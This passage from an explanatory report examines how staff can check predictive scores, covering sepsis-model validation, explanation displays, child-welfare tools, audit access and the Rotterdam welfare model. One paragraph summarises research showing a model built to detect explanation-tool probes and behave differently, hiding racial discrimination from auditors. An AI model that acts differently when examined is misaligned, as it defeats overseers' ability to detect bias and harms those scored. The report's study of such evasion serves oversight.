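Later studies found that the accuracy of the Epic sepsis model's first version depended heavily on the hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, found an average AUC of 0.65 across eleven sites. At one hospital it was 0.54, barely better than chance, and at two others it was 0.72. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that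 the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version did better than the first at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

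| Health system | Alert threshold | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory would have to relearn what the scores mean, since a score of 30 is well above the threshold at one and below it at the other. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

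The researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the system can't score them reliably. At Michigan, this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. The system caught 60 percent of the rest, or about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

The hospitals were also acting on the alerts during the study. The definition of sepsis required a clinician to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompted those orders could have helped a patient meet the definition, making the alert appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this but found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues' silent test also gave good results, which suggests that the improvement is real.

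But the high AUCs come partly from easy cases. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68 percent of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Under the definition used to train the system, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a ward nurse.

The result also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. For *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues silently ran a version without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston. Using one score per patient, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked at each hour whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for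 every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting patients makes the system look better than it is. Their one-score method ignores any false alarm that came more than eight hours before a patient's sepsis began. The hour-by-hour figure may be too low for other hospitals, since Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour period. Staff who have to answer every alert will still experience something closer to the hour-by-hour result.

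### What bedside staff could have noticed

Nurses using the first version would almost certainly have noticed the false alarms. But false alarms are weak evidence that a system is bad, because when sepsis is rare, most alerts are false even with the better second version. To distinguish a system that is right for 12 percent of flagged patients from one that is right for 25 percent, a nurse would need to know the outcomes of about 75 flagged patients.

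Missed cases would have been more informative. At Michigan, a nurse would have had to record ten consecutive patients with sepsis, and could have expected six or seven of them to have had no alert. If a system caught 80 percent of cases, seven or more misses in ten would happen about once in 1,000 such counts.

Nurses could also have recorded whether each alert came before or after treatment began. The first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so treatment the staff had already started could change the score. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged at Michigan, 660 received antibiotics promptly. The score could have sped up antibiotics for only the other 183, or 7 percent of all patients with sepsis.

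Some staff reached the right conclusion without a study. A cancer nurse in California told reporters that "everybody on my unit knows the sepsis warning system is not helpful," according to *'I don't ever trust Epic to be correct'* in Becker's Hospital Review. The nurse had sent patients to intensive care without the system issuing any alert. This is one person's impression, but it fits the finding that the system's first version did worse at hospitals with many cancer patients.

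Users can easily notice a sudden change in a system's alerts but may find it hard to interpret. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* that alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Staff would have seen the increase, but they could not have told from it whether patients were sicker or the system was mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis. They also could not have learned from the alerts that Epic had used billing codes to define the outcome.

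### Pooling the logs

Twenty-five workers can combine their logs only if they record the same things. They need to agree on the outcome, the waiting period, which score to use when a case has several, and how to handle siblings and repeat referrals. They also need to record the system's version and start a new count when the version changes.

Privacy is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. Wong, Currey and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and combined only the results, so no patient records left any site. Offices could likewise share only the number of cases and the number of outcomes for each score. They should merge very small groups, because "one removal among two children" in a small town could identify a family. Someone in each office still has to match the logged cases to later records, and staff need their employer's permission to keep the log.

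Pooling works best among people who use the same system on similar cases. The first Epic version had an average AUC of 0.65, but its AUC was 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at others, so the average would have misled staff at those hospitals. A pooled log should therefore show each site's results separately.

Checking scores against recorded outcomes requires an analyst who can link the records, allow for related cases and avoid reading too much into small differences. Even if all the displayed percentages are correct, a group that checks 20 scores can expect about one of its 95 percent confidence intervals to miss the true rate by chance.

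Few organisations seem set up to check scores against recorded outcomes. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI errors often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice one has no obvious way to share it more broadly.

### What a record of overrides can show

Many employers already record overrides, and pooling these records makes repeated complaints easy to spot. If 30 nurses on different wards dismiss alerts for patients with leukaemia, the system may be misreading that disease, though each nurse would see only a few such cases. Similarly, if the Allegheny screeners had logged each low score that contradicted a long family history, someone might have discovered the missing records much earlier.

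Overrides can't show how accurate a system is, because they include only cases where someone disagreed with the score. Suppose workers override 100 of 10,000 scores and are right 80 times. The system could have been right in almost all of the other 9,900 cases, or wrong in thousands of them.

The list also leaves out disagreement that staff kept to themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that the same California nurse was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for a patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. If the nurse follows the protocol, the record will show agreement. A separate box for "I disagree but am following the recommendation" would fix this if staff could tick it without getting into trouble.

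It is harder to establish whether the overrides were right, especially when hotline screeners override a high score. Suppose screeners investigate 100 children despite low scores, and 15 enter care, compared with 5 in every 100 other investigated children with the same scores. The screeners probably had information that the tool did not use. But suppose they close the referrals of 100 children with high scores, and 5 enter care. The screeners may have judged well, or the agency may have removed few of these children because it never visited them.

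## What explanations shown with the score add

With an opaque system, a nurse who suspects that a patient's leukaemia has set off a false sepsis alert has to guess what raised the score. A semi-transparent system shows part of how it reached the score, so the nurse might see that a high white-cell count contributed most to it. The table lists the four common displays.

| Display | Example | What it could reveal |
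|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | "Recent missed payment" | A fact that is wrong or belongs to someone else |
| Factor contributions | "Missed payment: −9 points" | A factor with an implausible size or direction |
| Similar cases | Two past applicants with much the same details, and whether they repaid | An unusual case, if even the closest matches look quite different |
| Confidence | "82% sure" | A borderline case, or one unlike those the developers trained the system on |

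Users can easily confuse confidence with risk. A 50 percent risk of default may be a well-founded estimate if half of several thousand similar applicants defaulted. Confidence figures need checking against outcomes, just as risk percentages do.

### How a contribution is worked out

The invented lender's formula starts at 60, subtracts 12 for a missed payment, and adds 8 for owning a home and 5 for ten years as a customer. A contribution usually measures how far one fact moves an applicant's score from the average. If 25 percent of applicants have missed a payment, 50 percent own a home and 40 percent are ten-year customers, the average score is 60 − 12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.4 = 63.

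To get each contribution, the software counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, subtracts the average, and multiplies by the weight.

| Fact | This applicant | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | yes | −12 × (1 − 0.25) | −9 |
| Owns a home | yes | 8 × (1 − 0.5) | +4 |
| Customer for ten years | no | 5 × (0 − 0.4) | −2 |

The contributions add up to −7, and the applicant's score is 63 − 7 = 56.

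A loan officer could misread this display in several ways. Without the missed payment, the applicant's score would be 12 points higher, not 9 as the officer might infer from the −9. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared applicants with approved borrowers, 90 percent of whom own a home, home ownership would contribute 0.8 points instead of 4, although the score would still be 56.

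Many systems use a method called SHAP to explain formulas with interactions. It adds the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction when each fact is added. Suppose two facts together lower the score by ten points, but neither lowers it alone. SHAP assigns −5 to each, although correcting either one would recover all ten points. Another common method, LIME, scores many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a weighted sum to the results.

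### What child-welfare screeners did with explanations

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed explanation displays with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, which was introducing a 1 to 20 risk score. When teams tried the score without explanations, one said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

The researchers mocked up several displays. Staff did not want to see similar past cases while making decisions, because they feared that judging a family by its resemblance to another would lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The main remaining display used SHAP to list the factors that had raised or lowered the score. Another let screeners change up to four factors and see the new score, much like the adjustable admissions model.

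Thirteen screeners then used the displays to complete 73 case analyses of old allegations. They called the factor contributions helpful in 92 percent of these analyses and the adjustable display helpful in 16 percent. They found a third display, which included how many children with the same score had been removed from home, helpful in 21 percent. They never listed the general ranking of factors as helpful. The screeners much preferred reasons for one family's score to information about how the model worked or what had happened to other children with that score.

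Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct errors in the model's reasoning. The screeners showed almost no interest in the model and tended to disregard it when they disagreed with it. This is understandable, because they normally had five to ten minutes per case and could not change the formula. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a score at least moderately was that it matched their own view (10 of 41 answers). A few mentioned how many risk or protective factors the display listed.

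One screener noticed that the display listed two parents' missing birth dates as lowering the risk, and could not imagine that this was protective. But the factor might still have improved the predictions, perhaps because the agency had incomplete records for families it had rarely dealt with. The screener would have needed data on outcomes to find out whether it did.

The study could not show whether explanations help screeners find wrong inputs. To protect privacy, the researchers combined real allegations with artificial factor values, so screeners had no matching family file to check. Some noticed discrepancies between the allegations and the values. The researchers also did not measure whether the explanations improved decisions.

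### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, some errors should have been obvious to anyone who could see the formula. For one invented apartment with 350 square feet and three bathrooms, the simpler model added three times as much for the bathrooms as for the floor area.

In three of the four experiments, showing people the formula made them worse at correcting the price of an unusual apartment. The exception was the third, in which everyone estimated all the prices before learning about the model. They may have noticed the strange layouts while making those estimates, which is another reason to judge a case before looking at the score. On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple visible formula about as closely as a hidden one with eight factors. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight factors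 with their weights did worst.

Those participants were lay people, and professionals might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

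Each clinician was to assess two patients alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without a model. The table shows how the models changed that accuracy, in percentage points.

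| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have given some protection, but clearly not full protection, because clinicians who saw them were still well below their unaided accuracy.

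Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician would have had to work out from a coloured patch over a bone that the model was in effect detecting old age. A line of text such as "aged over 80: pneumonia more likely" might have been easier to challenge, but the study did not test one.

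### Newer results

In November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues) reported a similar pattern. The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1, and half also read its explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time.

Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The advice was right 75 percent of the time, so explanations raised the overall share of correct decisions by about three percentage points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3). If the advice had been right half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gain would have been about one point.

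Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the overall advice more, although the researchers had made that advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions. Users of a score that combines several models, like the housing score built from three predictions, could likewise take agreement between the parts as proof that the total is right.

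Other studies also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The second rise was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)*, explanations barely changed accuracy (49.8 percent before, 48.8 percent after) but made people more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)* found that people followed predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation.

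Some of the more favourable results are weaker than they look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice would have improved their accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations and found that explanations improved overall performance. This is better evidence, though the review also lists the study among those where clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much.

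Explanations seem more useful when people can check them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots (2026)* tested links from a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. With the links, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. A scoring system could link "three past referrals" to the three reports, though a call screener may not have time to read them.

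### Similar cases with known outcomes

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared factor weights with similar past cases as ways to explain an AI's predictions. Twenty-six people, most with technical backgrounds, predicted either a person's income bracket or their profession. They first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with the AI's prediction. For half the cases they also saw factor weights from LIME, and for the other half they saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

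The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI was wrong on six. The accuracy figures below combine the published counts for the two tasks.

| Help available | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 44% |
| Prediction and factor weights | 88% | 21% |
| Prediction and two similar cases | 88% | 44% |

Factor weights and similar cases worked equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people shown factor weights did much worse than they had alone, while people shown similar cases did about as well as before. We can't attribute the whole drop to the factor weights, because no group saw the prediction without an explanation, and the wrong prediction alone may have misled people.

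The similar cases probably helped because they included evidence about the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong in 78 of the trials with similar cases, and in 23 of those it had also been wrong about both past cases. That never happened in the other 130 trials with similar cases, where the AI was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of the 23 trials, but in only 14 of the remaining 55 where the AI was wrong.

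The study is small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The display also needs outcome data that the agency can trust, which selective labels can make hard to get.

### Faithful explanations of bad scores

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system produced the score. The lender's table of contributions is faithful, because anyone can add up the numbers and get 56. But if homeowners turn out to default as often as tenants with the same record, they should not get the extra 4 points, even though the table reports those points correctly.

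Users may mistake an accurate explanation of the score for evidence about the case. Zytek and colleagues found that screeners mostly wanted explanations to give accurate information about the case. The researchers labelled contributions to the score "risk factors" and "protective factors" because screeners already used those terms. But a screener could take "protective factor" to mean that something is keeping the child safe, when it means only that the factor lowered the score.

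### Explanations that misdescribe the system

Methods like LIME generate an explanation separately from the score, and the explanation can be wrong about the scoring formula. For example, a lender might deduct 12 points from new customers for a missed payment and nothing from long-standing ones. If the explanation software tests equal numbers of both and fits a plain weighted sum, it will report a deduction of 6 points, which is wrong for every applicant.

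In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by testing the model on artificial variations of a case, which often look unlike real cases. The researchers built models that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless factor on records they detected as artificial. The explanations could then name the harmless factor and hide the role of race. Explanations can also mislead without bad intent, and Mishra and colleagues note that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

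The reasons a language model gives for its own score may sound convincing without describing what determined the score. If the reason given for a low score is a two-year employment gap, a recruiter can test it by filling the gap in an invented copy of the CV and running the copy several times. If the score doesn't change, the gap probably mattered little, although banding or an interaction with another fact could hide its effect.

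### Knowing what a score does not represent

Even an open and carefully explained score can leave people unsure of its limits. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard that grades the safety of AI models. Users can open each grade to see the tests behind it, with short descriptions and links to the sources.

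In a survey reported in September 2026, 21 people explored the dashboard freely and then rated their agreement with 13 statements on a five-point scale. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to "I understand what the displayed score represents", but only ten gave a 4 or 5 to understanding what it does not represent. Twelve felt able to distinguish a missing measurement from poor performance.

These figures measure how well people thought they understood the dashboard, and they come from a convenience sample. The dashboard also rates AI models, not families or patients. Still, a call screener could have the same difficulty. They may know that a 17 represents a predicted risk of removal but not realise that it isn't the chance that a visit would help, or that a zero beside "parent's jail history" may mean a missing record.

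### Which of the six questions an explanation helps with

Explanations probably help users most with checking inputs, provided the display shows the values the system used and the user has a file to compare them with. For this, "past referrals: 0" is more useful than a contribution of "−3" for past referrals.

A faithful explanation can also help users judge whether the score responds sensibly, since they may be able to see without any probing that a factor has a huge weight or moves the score in an odd direction. Users still need a second run to check whether the score is repeatable, but explanations can help them understand a change. The Allegheny supervisor whose case went from 14 to 7 could have compared two lists of contributions and looked for what had changed.

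The contributions shown with a score don't show its discrimination or calibration, because both depend on outcomes. Similar cases with known outcomes give a little evidence of accuracy, but two cases are far too few to check a displayed risk of 14 percent.

An explanation helps users judge whether a score is valid mainly if it names the outcome the score predicts. The health-care system that predicted costs could have listed a patient's illnesses and past treatment as the main reasons for a score, and a nurse might have found all of them sensible. Unless the screen also showed that the system predicted cost, the nurse would have had little reason to suspect that the score measured spending instead of need.

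## Documents, training and access that probing cannot replace

The nurse couldn't have found this out by testing the system, either. Running it on a thousand invented patients would have shown which facts raised the score, but not that the developers had trained it to predict spending.

Suppose one developer trains a tool to predict removals from home and another trains one to predict injuries, and the two formulas happen to give every child the same percentage. No probe can distinguish the tools, but a screener who reads "14 percent" still needs to know whether it is the chance of removal or of injury.

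Test runs also can't show where and when the developers collected their cases, how accurate the scores were for different groups, what changed between versions, or which faults the supplier already knows about. Rerunning a fixed set of cases may show that scores have changed since last month, but the reason is in the supplier's records.

### Eight questions for a supplier

A user who wants these facts has to ask for them, ideally through the employer, because a supplier is more likely to answer a customer. The first question should be what outcome the system was predicting, since an accuracy figure means little to someone who doesn't know that.

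*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool that was being trialled when Eiermann and colleagues recorded caseworkers' meetings. The table lists eight questions and the answers in that public report.

| Question | Answer for Douglas County |
|---|---|
| 1. What outcome does the score predict, over what period and for which cases? | Removal or placement within 24 months "if screened in", meaning if the county investigates |
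| 2. Whose cases did the developers use, and from when? | 221,519 child-referrals from 11 counties in and around Denver, January 2015 to September 2016 |
| 3. Which facts does the formula use, and which obvious ones does it leave out? | 460 candidate inputs, listed by type, without the final selection or the weights; nothing about what the caller alleges |
| 4. How accurate was it on cases the developers had held back? | Results for 66,716 held-back child-referrals from the whole area |
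| 5. How accurate was it for each group? | Removal rates at each score by race, ethnicity, age and gender, and a check against later severe harm |
| 6. Which version is on our screens, and what has changed? | A description of version 1, with no list of changes |
| 7. Which faults do you know of, and how would you notice a new one? | Incomplete matching of people to their records; automatic monitoring of the inputs |
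| 8. Who deals with a report of a wrong score? | An address for the developers, but no procedure for caseworkers |

These answers are good by the standards of the field, but some raise further questions. The report's summary describes the score as the likelihood of removal within two years and omits the condition "if screened in", which determines which children a worker should count when checking the displayed percentages. The description of the training data doesn't settle which children to count, because it doesn't mention leaving out the referrals that nobody investigated.

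It is also unclear whether the developers followed every child for the full 24 months, because they don't give an end date for the removal data. Their separate data on severe incidents ended in July 2017, less than two years after most of the referrals. If the removal data ended then too, some removals would be missing from the training set.

How caseworkers should read a score depends on the population used to set its bands. Douglas County is much richer than its neighbours, with a poverty rate of 3.7 percent, and fewer of its referred children enter care. The developers set the 20 bands to each hold one in twenty children across the whole Denver area, so Douglas children get more than their share of low scores. Fewer than one in twenty of them score 17, and a caseworker who assumed that a fifth of local children scored 17 or more would be wrong.

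For the fifth question, the developers checked whether high scores were also associated with severe harm recorded more than 60 days later. Children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident. The ratio was 5.6 for Hispanic children but only 1.4 for Black children, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 3.9, so for Black children there may have been no link. Vaithianathan and colleagues recommend telling call screeners that the link varies between racial groups, but their list of the main points in the staff training does not include this.

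They also describe the group differences as not statistically significant, saying that the intervals for all the groups overlap. In their own results, however, the interval for Hispanic children (3.2 to 10.0) does not overlap with the interval for children recorded as non-Hispanic (0.8 to 2.8). An employer with an analyst should have that person read the supplier's tables as well as the summary.

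The answer about faults is the easiest to use in daily work. The county's software linked people to their histories only if first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all matched exactly. If the caller didn't know a father's date of birth, the tool could miss his history. A caseworker who knows this can check for a missing date of birth whenever a family with a long record gets a low score. The county later adopted extra matching rules that the developers recommended, so the fault may now be less common.

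Few caseworkers will read a 37-page methodology report. An employer could put the eight answers on one page, with the date and version number at the top, and replace the page whenever the tool changes.

### How much access is enough

Researchers who study AI audits disagree about how far anyone can judge a system by running it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds everything inside the model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access provides information, such as the Douglas County report, about how the developers built, tested and deployed the system.

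"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors can't examine a system rigorously if they can only enter inputs and see the outputs. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs affects the findings. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. The AFST's screeners had a smaller version of this problem because they saw only the highest score on a referral. When a test exposes a failure, it gives few clues to the cause.

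Suppliers have an interest in arguing that an AI system can be checked without reading its source code. Casper and colleagues note that Google told European legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check a system, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call that claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that someone who has read all the documents may still not know how the finished system behaves, because the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, depending on the developer's settings and on chance. The reader has to run the system to find out. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and conclude that an auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box access also protects trade secrets, requires less technical skill, and lets the auditor reuse a test after the supplier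 switches to another type of model.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more than runs of the system, which can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The main difference is that Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want auditors to have it whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny.

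Both papers are about auditors, and some of their arguments apply better than others to a call screener. Much of the case for white-box access concerns specialists who use a model's weights to search for inputs that make it fail. A screener could do very little with the weights. Documents would be more useful, because a screener needs no technical skill to understand that the developers trained a tool on removals and not on injuries.

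Most frontline users don't have even black-box access, the minimum that Cen and Alur describe. An auditor with that access can choose any input, but a screener can change little more than the people and allegations on a saved referral. Cen and Alur also write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the system with the same data feeds that staff use. When the AFST's software was returning zeros during live calls, the formula itself was working properly, so an auditor who had typed correct inputs into it would have found nothing wrong.

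Runs are still useful for checking whether the documents are up to date. One Allegheny screener's rerun was enough to show that the AFST no longer ignored the current allegation. A frontline user would therefore do best to get the documents first and then check them with a few runs.

If the supplier won't publish its documents, one of the employer's analysts may be able to read them in confidence. Casper and colleagues suggest secure sites, non-disclosure agreements, and interfaces that let auditors run tests on a model without copying it. They note that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar arrangements. The analyst could then tell staff what they need to know without revealing the formula.

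### What inside access found in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model scored about 30,000 people a year on 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on recipients' appearance, and the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some of these investigations involved home visits, and small errors could cost people their benefits.

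Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for models like this one. Only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally included it in the code behind some charts. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public didn't get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its launch.

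To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be placed there as people with good Dutch. These were ordinary probes, but the journalists could run them on thousands of realistic records and control every input.

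The table shows which findings came from running the model and which needed something else.

| Finding | Source |
|---|---|
| Being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised the risk score | Runs of the model on altered records |
| "Fraud" in the training data included honest mistakes | Documentation |
| The training data had 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880 | Training data and population statistics |
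| About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent of recipients picked at random | Internal documents |
| The city had code for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often, but did not use it | Source code, confirmed by the city |

The finding about young people best shows why test runs are not enough. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher. A caseworker with a test copy could have discovered and measured this pattern, but could not have told from the runs whether the model had learned it from 52 young people or from 5,000.

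Internal documents also showed how little the model achieved. The city's own evaluation found that it was only 50 percent more accurate at finding fraud than picking people at random. If that figure applies to the 21 percent base rate, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule. An investigator who found a problem on every third visit might have thought the system was working well, without knowing that random visits would have found one on every fifth. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but either way the model was a poor basis for searching people's homes.

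Even with this access, Lighthouse Reports could not test whether the model was more often wrong about women than about men, because Rotterdam did not release the labels showing which people in the training data had committed fraud. A difference in scores between groups doesn't prove an error by itself, because one group may break the rules more often. The city accepted the general findings. It had already stopped using the model after its own checks found bias it could not remove.

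Like Rotterdam, France's social security agency left such tests undone. It confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An employer that asks a supplier about bias testing should also ask for the date and the results.

### Whether informed users will game the score

Agencies sometimes withhold information because they expect staff to misuse it. Allegheny County told its screeners little about the AFST for this reason. The worry is realistic, since some Wisconsin caseworkers raised their answers to get higher payments.

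*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), by Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, describes similar behaviour at a bank. The bank based its lending decisions on a rating model and rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. When an application failed, officers could change the entries and run the model again. They made more runs on applications that had first fallen just short of the cut-off than on those that had just cleared it, and the pattern shifted when the bank changed the cut-off. Loans that took more runs were also more likely to default, which should not have happened if the officers had only been correcting typing errors.

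The study supports the worry about gaming but gives weaker support for secrecy, because officers could get an application past the cutoff by trial and error. An officer with the full list of weights would presumably have needed fewer tries, but keeping the weights secret would not have stopped the practice.

The bank's officers also had a financial motive and control over the inputs. Allegheny's screeners have less control, because databases supply most of the inputs. A screener who wanted a particular result could still add an allegation or leave a relative off the referral. That is a reason to check those entries, but it hardly justifies leaving staff to guess what the tool uses. Some staff who have to guess override scores because of inputs the tool dropped years ago.

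An employer can also release information that is of little use for gaming the score and leave the weights with an analyst. A caseworker can learn which outcome the score predicts, where the training cases came from and how accurate the scores were for each group without learning which entry would turn a 16 into an 18.

Known faults are harder to deal with. A worker who learns that a missing date of birth can hide a father's history could leave the date out to get a lower score. But if nobody tells the staff, honest workers will leave dates out without realising that it matters. Accidental omissions are probably much more common than deliberate ones, and software could reduce both by asking for a reason whenever the date is blank.

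Employers can also monitor reruns. Berg and colleagues could study the gaming because the bank had recorded every run, and a manager could look for the same pattern. Repeated runs on a live case will be easier to spot if staff have a separate test copy for their probes.

### What short training achieves

Vaithianathan and colleagues report that Douglas County's three-hour training dealt mostly with policy and that some caseworkers didn't know afterwards which records the tool used.

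About three months before the launch, the county had also tried a more promising exercise. Staff reviewed recent referrals and made a decision on each, then saw the score and discussed whether to change their minds. Afterward, they learned what the original team had decided and what had happened to the family in the following months. Participants agreed that the scores had made them think more about family history. Nobody measured whether their decisions improved, and a few months is too short to test a two-year prediction, but the exercise at least gave staff some of the outcome feedback that their job rarely provides.

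Experiments on lay people suggest that general lessons about AI do little to help them. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior in a high-risk decision task* (2023), Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues asked 410 people to decide which mushrooms were safe to pick, with help from an app that identified them from photographs. Some participants also received information on how the AI worked, but it had no effect on how well they did.

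Lessons about a particular model may help some people. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022) compared several short tutorials. After an interactive tutorial on the model they were about to use, people who were good at the task relied on it less where they could do better themselves. None of the tutorials changed weaker participants' reliance on the model. This is discouraging for new staff, who probably need the most help.

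Practice with a model's mistakes can also backfire. In an experiment with 234 participants, Gaole He, Abri Bharos and Ujwal Gadiraju of Delft University of Technology had people examine a system's errors before working with it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports that people then relied on the system less in general and did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have put people off.

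A trainer could reduce this risk by choosing practice cases in which the system is right as often as it is in real use. If the system is right in 85 percent of real cases, it should be right in 17 of 20 practice cases. A trainer who shows only the three failures will give staff a false impression of the system's accuracy.

Training probably works better when it warns people about specific kinds of cases, as the note about unusual apartment layouts did. A call screener might benefit from a one-sentence warning about missing dates of birth, shown on the same screen as the score. Researchers have not yet tested this on working screeners.

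### What the law requires

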